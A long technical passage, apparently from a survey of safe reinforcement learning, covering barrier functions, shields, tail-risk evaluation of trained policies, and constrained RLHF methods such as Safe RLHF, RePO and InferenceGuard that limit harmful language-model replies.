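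If the designer knows that braking can be as weak as 6 m/s², they can use $h=\text{distance}-v^2/12$. On a dry road, the car then has to keep 8.3 m more distance at 20 m/s than it needs, which makes every trip take longer. A weaker guarantee holds when the errors are small disturbances with a known bound. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) proves that in that case the system stays in an enlarged version of the safe set. The designer can allow for this by making the original set smaller.

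Ames and colleagues add that if noise pushes the system out of the safe set, a controller that still obeys the barrier condition there will drive it back. This requires some control in reserve. The car in the example has none because the formula already assumes full braking, so once $h$ is negative, full braking can only keep it constant. With the cautious formula on a dry road, however, braking at 8 m/s² raises $h$ again.

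A shield can fail more abruptly than a barrier function. In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield only has to work in environments that match its model, so once the environment does something the model rules out, the game counts as won and the shield allows every action. If the tank's inflow can really reach 3 litres a second, the agent may open the valve at 93 litres and the level may pass 100. By then, the shield may have stopped restricting the agent altogether. An operator would want an alarm at the first observation that contradicts the model.

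#### The safe set

Using the distance to the wall, the quantity in the requirement itself, as $h$ makes the filter brake too late. With $\kappa=0.1$, the distance may fall by at most a tenth in each step. A car at 20 m/s covers 2 m per step, so the filter does nothing until the car is 20 m from the wall, 5 m past the last point where it could have stopped. By 19.6 m, the filter requires full braking, and at the next step it requires more braking than the car can produce.

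The reason is that braking changes the speed at once but changes the distance only through the speed. The rate of change of the distance is $-v$, which does not contain $b$. The 2016 paper on quadratic programmes gives constructions for requirements of this kind, but they may fail when the controls have limits, as brakes do, and the paper describes the design of barrier functions in that case as an open question. A decade later, Wang and colleagues still find no universal formula, but they compare the available methods. According to them, a numerical reachability calculation comes closest to the largest safe set if the equations of motion are known and the state has few variables. Formulas for special types of system need almost no computation but are harder to design when the controls have limits. For systems with many state variables, they recommend learning the function with a neural network.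 If a learned $h$ is positive in even one state where a crash is already unavoidable, the car's problem recurs in that state.

#### An available action

A valid barrier function guarantees at least one allowed action in each state, but two valid functions together may not. Suppose another car follows the first so closely that a second barrier function allows braking of at most 4 m/s², while avoiding the wall requires at least 6 m/s². The quadratic programme has a solution with either condition alone but none with both. Ames and colleagues face a milder version of this conflict when they combine a safety condition with a performance condition. They let the programme violate only the performance condition, for a penalty. When both conditions concern safety, somebody has to decide beforehand which one may be violated. The alternative is to compute one safe set for both requirements, as the shield's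 game does, so that the car never gets that close to the wall with another car right behind it.

#### Sensing and timing

If the sensor reads 20 m/s but the car's true speed is 22 m/s, the car needs 30.25 m to stop and crashes from 30 m away even if it brakes fully at once. At 20 m/s, a quarter-second delay between measurement and braking uses 5 m, which is the entire margin.

A continuous-time barrier condition that holds at each check may still fail before the next one. Suppose $h=1.5$ m at 20 m/s and the designer chose $\alpha(h)=15h$. The condition then lets the margin shrink at up to 22.5 m/s, so the filter allows the car to coast, and 0.1 seconds later $h$ is −0.5 m. *Control Barrier Functions for Cyber-Physical Systems and Applications to NMPC* (2021) uses a stricter condition that accounts for everything the system could do before the next check. The discrete-time condition does not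 have this problem, but it constrains $h$ only at the ends of the steps. A fast drone could be on one side of a thin pole at one step and on the other side at the next, with a positive $h$ both times.

### Learning behind a filter

Researchers brought filters into reinforcement learning partly to make training safe. Zhao and colleagues describe a 2019 method by Richard Cheng and co-authors that uses a barrier function to filter a policy's actions while it learns. The method starts from a known approximate model of the system, in which the action has a linear effect, and uses a Gaussian process to learn the difference between the model and reality. A quadratic programme then corrects each action to satisfy the discrete-time condition above. Data from training improve the model, so the filter becomes more accurate as the policy improves. Zhao and colleagues point out that the safety guarantee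 depends strongly on the linear form and on a well-calibrated Gaussian process, which limits the method's use on systems that are complex or have many state variables.

The safety layer, an earlier method that Gal Dalal and co-authors introduced in 2018, needs no equations of motion. It learns to predict the cost and corrects each action so that the predicted cost stays within the limit. According to the survey, the method's guarantee assumes linear cost functions. For example, if the predicted cost of an action $a$ is $0.3+0.5a$ and the limit is 0.5, the layer reduces any action above 0.4 to 0.4. If the true cost is $0.3+0.5a+0.5a^2$, the corrected action has a cost of 0.58, which exceeds the limit.

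Later methods differ mainly in how they replace a rejected action. Conservative Safety Critics, a 2020 method in the same survey, draws new actions from the policy until a learned estimate of future danger falls below a threshold. For continuous actions, this has the same effect as a mask, because the accepted actions keep their relative probabilities. Resampling is slow when the policy favours unsafe actions. If only 2% of draws are acceptable, the agent needs 50 per step on average. Zhao and colleagues prefer to adjust the proposed action, since resampling takes time and may reduce reward. The Unrolling Safety Layer of 2022 changes the action in small steps in the direction that lowers the predicted cost. According to the survey, it reached zero violations after training on various benchmarks, although a formal guarantee would require a perfect cost estimate. All these methods depend on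 a learned estimate, so they cannot reject an action whose danger is absent from their data.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields built from known models, which don't have that problem. In a simulation of a car driving round a block, the agent with a shield never crashed and learned faster, while the agent without one was still crashing at the end of training. In the water tank, agents found the best policy with or without a shield, but those with one found it much sooner. In an Atari submarine game, the shield enforced two rules about when to surface and made no difference to the score.

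In one grid-world experiment, a robot had to avoid a moving opponent, and the method of replacing unsafe actions affected the route it learned. The agent either proposed one action or ranked three, and the shield executed the first safe one. The agent found the shortest path only when it ranked three actions and received no penalty for unsafe proposals. Otherwise, it learned a worse route. A ranking preserves more of the policy's preferences and lets the agent learn about up to four actions from one step.

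A filter can also lower the best achievable reward but never raise it, and a cautious safe set lowers it further. The car whose filter assumes a wet road will always drive more slowly near walls. Filters can have other side effects, such as the smaller gaps to other vehicles that result from the driving filter that shares out a remaining budget.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* makes the broader point that a filter can make the running system safe but does not look for the best policy under the constraint. If the designer adds a filter after training, the policy may end up in states it never saw in training, as with the robot that stops in front of a person because it has never needed to go round one. Training with the filter in place avoids this, because the policy learns what happens after a correction. Alshiekh and colleagues show that the shield and the environment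 together form an ordinary Markov decision process, so algorithms that converge without a shield also converge with one. For this to hold, the policy generally has to observe the shield's state. In the tank, the agent has to know how long the valve has been open, or it cannot tell why the shield overrides it.

### When the filter is removed

A policy trained behind a mask learns almost nothing about the forbidden actions, because their gradient is zero. Suppose training raises the delivery robot's score for going left to 3 and lowers its scores for stopping and going right to 0. The score for going forward, which the mask forbids, stays at 1. If an operator then removes the mask, the robot has an 11% chance of going forward into the person.

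Huang and Ontañón measured the effect by removing the mask from their trained agents. The average return fell from 40 to 33.5 on the smallest map and to about 17 on the two largest. On the largest map, the agents tried to use an invalid unit about 150 times in an episode of at most 200 steps. They still did much better than agents trained with penalties, so their training remained useful without the mask. An invalid move in a game only wastes time, but a policy that relied on the mask this often to avoid collisions would be dangerous without it.

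When a filter replaces actions, what the policy learns depends on how the program assigns rewards. If the program credits the reward to the proposed action, training doesn't favour safe proposals. In the example with the person 1.5 m ahead, proposals of 0.8 m/s and 2 m/s both become 0.5 m/s and earn the same reward. Alshiekh and colleagues note that the best policy can then include unsafe proposals. If the program instead penalizes unsafe proposals, the policy learns to avoid many of them without ever causing a violation, but it may learn worse routes, as in the grid world. Even then, Alshiekh and colleagues say, some unsafe proposals may survive training, so the filter has to stay on.

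## Measuring whether a trained policy is safe

A policy trained under a budget can still far exceed it, and a safety filter can be based on a wrong model, so an evaluator has to test the finished policy. Costs logged during training aren't enough because they come from earlier versions of the policy. The basic procedure is to stop all learning, run the policy for many complete episodes, and record the undiscounted cost of every step.

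### Six measurements

The evaluator can calculate six quantities from these records:

- The mean episode cost, which is what a standard budget limits.
- The share of episodes whose total cost exceeds the budget.
- The average excess, which is the mean amount by which episodes exceed the budget, counting zero for those that stay within it.
- The CVaR of the worst 10% of episodes.
- The largest cost of any single step.
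- The share of steps at which a safety filter changed the policy's action, if there is a filter.

The first five can disagree sharply. Suppose a crash again costs the delivery robot 1,000, against a budget of 25. Here are four invented sets of 100 episodes:

| Episodes | Mean cost | Over budget | Average excess | CVaR, worst 10% | Worst step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 cost 0, 10 cost 100 | 10 | 10% | 7.5 | 100 | 1 |
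| 99 cost 0, one crash | 10 | 1% | 9.75 | 100 | 1,000 |
| All cost 30 | 30 | 100% | 5 | 30 | 1 |
| All cost 24 | 24 | 0% | 0 | 24 | 1 |

The robot with ten bad episodes and the robot with one crash have the same mean cost and the same CVaR, although only the second has hit somebody. The robot with a cost of 30 in every episode is the only one that fails a limit on the mean, but it has a lower average excess and a far lower CVaR than the two with rare bad episodes.

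The filter count is useful because a policy behind a filter can have zero cost only because the filter keeps correcting it. A robot that never leaves its charging station scores well on all six measurements, so the evaluator has to report the reward next to them. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) counts an episode as a failure if the agent exceeds the budget or does not complete the task.

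Mean cost can be misleading because it can fall even as high-cost episodes become more common. In one study, researchers ran each policy for 10,000 episodes per test condition on tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. When they added small random errors to the sensor readings of a simulated robot that has to reach goals among hazards, its mean cost fell from 29.3 to 26.1, but the share of episodes with a cost above 100 rose from 2.1% to 8.2%.

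### Fewer violations, but larger ones

The average excess combines how often a policy goes over budget with how far it goes over. If $C$ is an episode's total cost,

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0,C-d)]=\Pr[C>d]\;\times\;\mathbb{E}[C-d\,|\,C>d]$$

A policy can therefore halve its violation rate without lowering its average excess, if its remaining violations are twice as large. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) found nearly this in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. They study agents whose network weights stay fixed after training, and which adapt to a new task by reading a record of their own earlier episodes on it. In two of the tasks, a simulated robot has to run without breaking a speed limit that it can discover only from its costs.

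One method, Safe AD, imitates recorded episodes of a teacher that searches for the limit and then respects it. The other, A-Lag, adds a price on the predicted cost of each action, a Lagrange multiplier that it adjusts after every episode. The results were:

| Task | Method | Episodes over budget | Average overshoot in those episodes | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Safe AD | 35.6% | about 6 | about 2.2 |
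| Ant | A-Lag | 18.4% | about 12 | about 2.2 |
| HalfCheetah | Safe AD | 12.3% | about 20 | 2.5 |
| HalfCheetah | A-Lag | 15.8% | about 13 | about 2.0 |

In Ant, turning on A-Lag's Lagrange multiplier, rather than holding it at zero, reduced the share of episodes that went over budget from 21.0% to 18.4% but raised the average excess from 1.56 to 2.23. One possible reason is that A-Lag predicts only the cost of the next step, so it cannot foresee a high-cost episode.

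In HalfCheetah, A-Lag had the lower mean cost but broke its budget more often. Kwon and colleagues criticize earlier work for reporting only mean cost, because each deployment has its own budget and a low average can hide violations of the smaller budgets. They recommend reporting the violation rate and the average excess. Their figures average over three training runs.

### The worst tenth of episodes

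The most direct test of whether budgets on expected cost control bad episodes is the study by Tetteh and Fleming. They trained five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium with a budget of 25. Four were CPO and the Lagrangian versions of PPO, TRPO and SAC, and the fifth was FOCOPS, another method for expected budgets. They then ran each final policy for 100 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, with a new layout of hazards each time, and called a policy tail-safe if its CVaR for the worst 10% was at most 25. No policy in this table was:

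| Task | Algorithm | Training runs | Return | Mean cost | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
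| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

The CVaR was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Only the CPO policy fits the paper's title, *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, because it met the budget on average but exceeded it in the tail. Its return of 2.9 shows that it hardly attempted the task. The policies in the other eight rows had mean costs of 47 to 87, so they also exceeded the average budget they were trained to meet.

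#### Stricter constraints

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four families of stricter method on PointGoal1 and PointButton1, in 38 training runs:

- One learned which states can still lead to safety and maximized reward only there.
- Another gave the policy its remaining budget as an input and penalized it for overspending, as in Sauté RL.
- A third raised the Lagrange multiplier according to the worst recent episodes instead of the average.
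- The last predicted the whole distribution of future cost for each action and penalized its upper end.

All four failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost grew, their return fell towards zero, but their CVaR stayed above about 130 on PointGoal1, where it often rose, and between 200 and 420 on PointButton1.

A robot can keep incurring costs even after it gives up on its task. Tetteh and Fleming did not isolate the cause, but they suggest that hazards lie where the robot has to go, so penalizing hazards also discourages the task. In their plots of other navigation policies, the highest-cost episodes accumulate costs over much of their length, as would happen if the robot got stuck on a hazard.

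#### Tasks where the tail could be controlled

The results were much better on four locomotion tasks, in which a simulated robot has a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit. On HalfCheetah, the Lagrangian versions of SAC and PPO had CVaRs of 597 and 581. OQ-SAC, which Tetteh and Fleming adapted from earlier work, penalizes the predicted worst cases and explores optimistically. It had a CVaR of zero and a return close to those of the Lagrangian methods. It was tail-safe in every training run on three of the four tasks, and in four out of five runs on Walker2d.

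However, a designer may not need the new method. Removing either of its main components left OQ-SAC tail-safe on the two tasks where this was tested. Ordinary SAC-Lagrangian also became tail-safe on both tasks when its training budget was 5 or 10 instead of 25, although on HalfCheetah it then earned about 40% less return than OQ-SAC. Each of these lower budgets had only one training run.

None of the methods the researchers compared, including OQ-SAC, was tail-safe on any of four navigation tasks. They explain the difference between tasks by how often a policy produces episodes that are both safe and rewarding. On HalfCheetah, the OQ-SAC policy they examined stayed within budget in all 200 episodes, with a median return of 2,931. On PointGoal2, safe episodes earned almost nothing. On PointButton1, some safe episodes earned a high return, but only 7% of episodes were safe.

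This describes the successful policies well, but it does not predict which tasks allow them. Tetteh and Fleming call it an association, and acknowledge that every success was in locomotion and every failure in navigation. To separate the two, they varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, with one training run per setting. With one, four and eight hazards, the return stayed near 27 while the CVaR rose from 41 to 82 and then 177. With 16 hazards, the return fell to 6.8 and the CVaR reached 397. The policy was not tail-safe even with one hazard, so the experiment did not find the point at which control becomes possible.

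The share of safe episodes doesn't measure how far the unsafe ones exceed the budget. In the run with two hazards, the policy stayed within budget in 94% of episodes, but its ten worst episodes had a total cost of 1,162, for a CVaR of 116. Four of those ten were within budget and contributed at most 100, so the other six must have averaged at least 177 each, seven times the budget.

The CVaR estimates are also rough, because each depends on ten episodes. Suppose 5% of a policy's episodes cost 100 and the rest cost nothing. Its true CVaR is 50, twice the budget. A sample of 100 episodes has a 12% chance of containing at most two that cost 100, in which case the estimate is 20 or less and the policy passes. Tetteh and Fleming reduce this risk by calling a method safe only if every training run passes. Three such policies would all pass about once in 600 attempts.

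### How many episodes a claim needs

An evaluator who sees no violations still cannot conclude that the rate is zero. If a policy violates its limit in a fraction $p$ of episodes, the chance that $n$ independent episodes contain no violation is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, gives upper limits on the failure rate of 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50. It takes 300 clean episodes to support a rate below 1%, and 30,000 to support one below 1 in 10,000. If the delivery robot makes ten decisions a second, each 1,000-step episode lasts 100 seconds, and 30,000 of them would take about 35 days of continuous driving.

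If some episodes fail, the evaluator needs to run more of them. GS and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which at 90% confidence is the failure rate at which there would be only a 10% chance of seeing no more failures than were observed. To show with this confidence that a policy fails in at most 5% of episodes, an evaluator needs 45 episodes with no failures, 77 with one, 306 with ten or 2,275 with 100. The number of episodes needed grows quickly as the observed failure rate approaches 5%.

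GS and colleagues suggest running more episodes only while a pass still looks possible. This saves time but weakens the guarantee if the evaluator stops at the first pass. Suppose the true failure rate is exactly 5% and the evaluator checks after 45, 77 and 105 episodes. The policy then has an 18% chance of passing at one of the three checks, instead of the nominal 10%. The evaluator should fix the number of episodes in advance or use a test designed for early stopping. *Physical AI* describes such a test for comparing robot policies, which reduces the number of trials by up to 32%.

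Comparing policies also takes many trials. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives the example of two policies that succeed in 13 and 14 of 20 trials, a difference too small to show which is better. Distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy, according to *Physical AI*.

A claim about the mean cost can be harder to support than one about the violation rate, because a single episode can cost up to 1,000. GS and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that costs have a known minimum and maximum. After 10,000 episodes with a mean of 29.3, it gives an upper bound of 44.3 on the true mean. This margin of 15 shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so reducing it to 1 would take about 2.25 million episodes. A method that uses the observed spread of costs may need fewer.

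All these figures assume that episodes are independent and that the test conditions resemble those in which the policy will work. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials can be correlated because they share a set-up, an operator or a continuous run. For example, three hundred trips along one corridor on one afternoon give little evidence of how safe the policy will be in the canteen at noon.

The result also depends on the budget. GS and colleagues trained policies with a cost limit of 25 but mostly judged them against a limit of 100. The next table shows their upper bounds on the share of failed episodes for TRPO-Lagrangian at other budgets, averaged over nine levels of small disturbance. GS and colleagues accept a policy if the bound is at most 5%.

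| Task | Budget 25 | Budget 50 | Budget 100 | Budget 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 80% | 38% | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| Car, goal | 46% | 22% | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| Point robot, goal | 48% | 20% | 3.3% | 1.2% |

On this measure, a policy that looks acceptable at a budget of 100 fails badly at the budget it was trained under. Evaluators have to justify the test budget by the harm it allows, not by the test results.

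### Checking a limit on every step

No number of episodes without a violation can show that a policy will never violate a limit. A claim that it respects the limit at every step therefore needs an argument about how the system works, and the evaluator has to test that argument's assumptions.

*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) gives a typical argument that a filter keeps a system safe. At each step, the filter keeps a backup plan that ends in a set of states known to be safe. If it has such a plan now, it can extend the plan by one step, so it will also have one at the next step. By induction, the system stays safe for as long as the filter runs. The argument covers every step without sampling any, but it fails if the system doesn't behave as the model predicts.

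An evaluator can test the assumptions behind a filter like this:

| Assumption | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The model's errors stay within a known bound | Compare predicted and actual next states, with load and friction at their extremes | An error larger than the bound |
| The system can stay safe from every state in the safe set | Start at the edge of the set and use a policy that always heads for the hazard | The safety margin becomes negative |
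| Some action always passes | Count the steps at which the filter finds no allowed action | Any such step |
| The filter reacts in time | Run it at its real checking rate, with realistic delays | The margin shrinks more between checks than predicted |

These tests can reveal a problem long before an accident. *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (2026), for example, accounts for the difference between the real system's safety margin and its model's. An evaluator can measure that difference in ordinary runs. If it exceeds the assumed bound even once, the guarantee does not apply, even if nothing has gone wrong.

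A safety filter should be tested with a bad policy, because a well-trained one rarely approaches the limit and so hardly tests the filter. In *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested a barrier-function filter on a simulated small drone, with a policy that always gave the same command. The drone left the safe set even though the filter checked the command 1,000 times a second.

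The cause was a gap in the filter's logic. A barrier-function filter restricts an action according to its immediate effect on the safety margin. In this example, the margin depended on position and speed, and at zero speed no command had an immediate effect on it. The filter therefore allowed every command at zero speed, and very large ones at speeds near zero, even when they would carry the drone out of the safe set moments later. Brunke and colleagues urge practitioners to add further checks, before or during operation. A follow-up, *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig, 2024), derives a limit on the time between checks and proposes combining several barrier functions.

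This failure also affects how to interpret a low count of filter interventions. In ordinary use, a low count may mean that the policy has learned to stay within the limit. But when the policy always heads for the hazard, the filter should intervene often near the edge of the safe set, so a low count there suggests that the filter isn't working.

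## Average harm and per-response harm in language-model training

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and its action is the next token, a word or part of a word. An episode is usually one reply, so a designer can limit the average harm of the model's replies or the harm of each reply.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the most popular way to train a language model to follow human preferences. People compare replies to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred reply a higher score. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to earn high scores. The reward model gives a single score for both helpfulness and harmlessness, which conflict when a user asks for help with something dangerous.

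### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators labelled every reply as safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation and self-harm. They then ranked the replies to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings were used to train the reward model $R$. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels were used to train a cost model $C$, which gives harmful replies a positive score and harmless ones a negative score.

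The original goal was a limit on every reply, $C(x,y)\le0$ for each prompt $x$ and reply $y$. Dai and colleagues considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\,y\sim\pi}\big[R(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\,y\sim\pi}\big[C(x,y)\big]\le d$$

Here $D$ is the distribution of training prompts. This is a CMDP in which the whole cost arrives with the last token. A Lagrange multiplier, updated using a moving average of recent costs, sets the weight on cost.

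"Safe RLHF" reports training Alpaca-7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, for three rounds with limits on average cost of 0, −3 and −3. From the second round, researchers added prompts they had written to provoke harmful replies. Annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's replies to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human evaluators also compared the two models' replies. The final model's Elo rating, a score computed from such comparisons as in chess, was 364 points higher for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 238 points means winning about 80% of comparisons. Seven versions trained on reward minus cost, with a fixed weight on cost from 0.01 to 100, did not balance helpfulness and harmlessness as well.

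The model is small by current standards, so these numbers are mainly of historical interest, but the formulation is still used. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) restates it as a starting point, and *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies it to models that process images as well as text. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and sets the balance between reward and cost while the model generates text.

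### How harmless replies make room for harmful ones

Suppose a model gives ten replies, nine with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8. The average is −0.1, so the model meets a limit of zero, although one reply in ten is clearly harmful.

Because costs can be negative here, Markov's inequality no longer limits how often a costly reply can occur. If every harmful reply has a cost of $h$ and every harmless one a cost of $-s$, a limit of zero on the average cost allows a harmful share of up to $s/(s+h)$. With costs of 5 and −10, up to two thirds of replies can be harmful. Lowering the limit to −3, as Dai and colleagues did, still allows 47% to be harmful.

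The size of a negative cost doesn't measure any benefit that could make up for harm elsewhere. The safety labels train the cost model so that

$$\Pr[\text{reply is harmful}]=\frac{1}{1+e^{-C(x,y)}}$$

A cost of −3 means a 5% chance that the reply is harmful, and a cost of −10 means about 0.005%. Lowering one reply's cost from −3 to −10 makes the cost model slightly more certain that a probably harmless reply is harmless, but it lowers the average enough to offset another reply with a cost of 5, which is 99.3% likely to be harmful.

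The average also depends on the mix of prompts. If the model in the first example gives the costly reply to every dangerous request, it passes when such requests make up 10% of prompts. When they make up 20%, its average cost is 0.8 and it fails, although its behaviour is the same.

Peng, Guo and colleagues call this effect "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). They tested it on prompts for which Alpaca-7B's average cost was below zero even though nearly half its replies were unsafe. Further training with Safe RLHF did not make the model safer, because its average cost already satisfied the constraint.

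### Counting only the harmful replies

Peng and colleagues' method, RePO, replaces each cost with $\{C\}^+=\max(C,0)$, so a harmless reply counts as zero however negative its score. In the first example, this raises the average cost from −0.1 to 0.8. Requiring the new average to be zero sets a zero budget, which is equivalent to a limit on every reply. As with any zero budget, the weight on cost can only rise during training. Peng and colleagues cap this weight, so the method penalizes harm but doesn't forbid it.

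In practice, the algorithm sorts each batch of replies into safe and unsafe ones. It trains the model on reward alone for the safe replies, and on reward minus weighted cost for the unsafe ones. The model therefore gains nothing by making a safe reply more cautious.

The tests used Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters. The comparison included SACPO, a method that trains directly on people's comparisons, with a fixed balance between helpfulness and safety. The table gives the change in average reward from the starting model, the average cost, and the share of safe replies according to the cost model and to GPT-4:

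| Starting model | Method | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
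| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

On Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF brought the average cost almost 7 units below the limit, but nearly a quarter of its replies were unsafe. RePO had the largest share of safe replies on both models and did not lower the reward.

The two safety columns are not directly comparable. The GPT-4 figures come from different prompts, many of them written to elicit harmful replies, and the cost model that scored the replies was also used in training. GPT-4 also rated RePO's replies above the starting model's far more often than the reverse, but it was instructed to prioritize harmlessness, so these ratings are weak evidence about helpfulness.

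### High confidence and worst cases

A model's average cost on a sample of prompts can be below the limit by luck, even when its true average is above it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called HC-RLHF. The method sets some prompts aside and trains on the rest, requiring the average cost plus a margin to stay within the limit. It then uses the prompts it set aside to calculate an upper confidence bound on the average cost. If the bound exceeds the limit, HC-RLHF returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. The probability of returning a model whose true average is over the limit is at most a chosen $\delta$, such as 10%.

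This is a stronger guarantee about the average, but it does not limit individual replies. The model with nine replies at −1 and one at 8 has a true average of −0.1. With 4,000 test prompts and $\delta=0.1$, the margin is about 0.05, so that model passes about 86% of the time.

In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the limit, but its true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence. In a single trial at each of five limits on Llama3.2-3B, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest, −9 and −12. GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's replies more helpful than Safe RLHF's on 55 of 100 prompts and less helpful on 30, so the extra caution did not visibly reduce helpfulness.

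One weakness of HC-RLHF is that its cost model learns only from rankings, without safety labels. Adding 5 to the cost of every reply leaves the rankings unchanged, so the data do not determine which replies should have a cost of zero. The guarantee therefore keeps the average cost below a number that may not mark the boundary between harmless and harmful replies.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain the whole distribution of costs. Their method, RAD, sorts the costs of the trained model and of a reference model from lowest to highest and compares them rank by rank. If $Q_\pi(q)$ is the cost that a fraction $q$ of the trained model's replies do not exceed, and $Q_{\text{ref}}(q)$ is the same for the reference, the constraint is

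$$\int_0^1\max\big(0,\;Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q)\big)\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa$$

The trained model is meant to be less harmful than the reference model at every rank, but the formula doesn't enforce this because it ignores ranks where the trained model is worse. Suppose the reference model's replies are the nine at −1 and the one at 8, and training changes them to nine at −3 and one at 12. The left-hand side is 1.8, so the trained model meets a requirement of $\kappa=1$ even though its worst reply is more harmful than before. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that this measure alone does not guarantee an improvement at every rank.

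RAD also allows different weights for different ranks. With all the weight on the top 10% of costs, the left-hand side is zero in this example and the new model fails the constraint. The constraint then depends only on the tail, as a limit on CVaR does. It still compares the model with a reference rather than a fixed standard, so a harmful reference makes it easy to meet. In the paper's tests, models trained with RAD were more harmless than those trained with Safe RLHF, including on prompts unlike the training data, and their helpfulness remained competitive.

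*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes risk-averse RLHF, a 2024 method that applies CVaR to the reward rather than to a separate cost. The method maximizes the average reward of the lowest-scoring fraction of replies, so a harmful reply falls into that fraction only if the reward model gives it a low score.

### A budget for each reply

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, aim to keep every reply within a budget without retraining the model. Their method, InferenceGuard, extends the idea behind Sauté RL and tracks the remaining budget as the model writes. It draws 128 continuations of 32 tokens each, scores them for reward and remaining budget, and continues from the best quarter. If no continuation is within budget, it draws again and avoids the tokens that the failed attempts used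 at each position. A small network can predict from the model's internal state whether the finished reply will stay within budget.

The budget was 10 in the tests. Beaver-v3 is the final model from Safe RLHF, and the rows labelled "beam search" use the same kind of search and budget but don't avoid failed tokens:

| Model | Method | Average reward | Average cost | Replies within budget | Seconds per reply |
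|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.15 | 1.33 | 29.5% | 1.1 |
| Alpaca-7B | Best of 500, fixed price on cost | 5.51 | −1.44 | 54.0% | 145 |
| Alpaca-7B | Beam search, 256 continuations | 8.69 | 0.55 | 61.8% | 82 |
| Alpaca-7B | InferenceGuard with extra network | 6.81 | −1.01 | 91.0% | 71 |
| Beaver-v3 | None | 5.83 | −2.89 | 75.9% | 1.2 |
| Beaver-v3 | Beam search, 128 continuations | 10.31 | −2.94 | 97.4% | 39 |
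| Beaver-v3 | InferenceGuard | 10.26 | −2.96 | 99.7% | 39 |

The method with a fixed weight on cost had the lowest average cost of the four Alpaca results, but almost half its replies were over budget. InferenceGuard kept far more replies within budget, but it earned somewhat less reward than beam search and took more than a minute per reply. On Beaver-v3, which was already fairly safe, it lost almost no reward.

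The theorem behind InferenceGuard states that the best policy in the enlarged problem keeps every reply within budget with probability one, provided that its expected penalty is finite. InferenceGuard doesn't find that policy. If its last attempt produces no continuation within budget, it uses one that is over budget, which helps explain why 9% of Alpaca's replies fail. A designer could make it refuse to answer instead, as long as the cost model scores the refusal as within budget.

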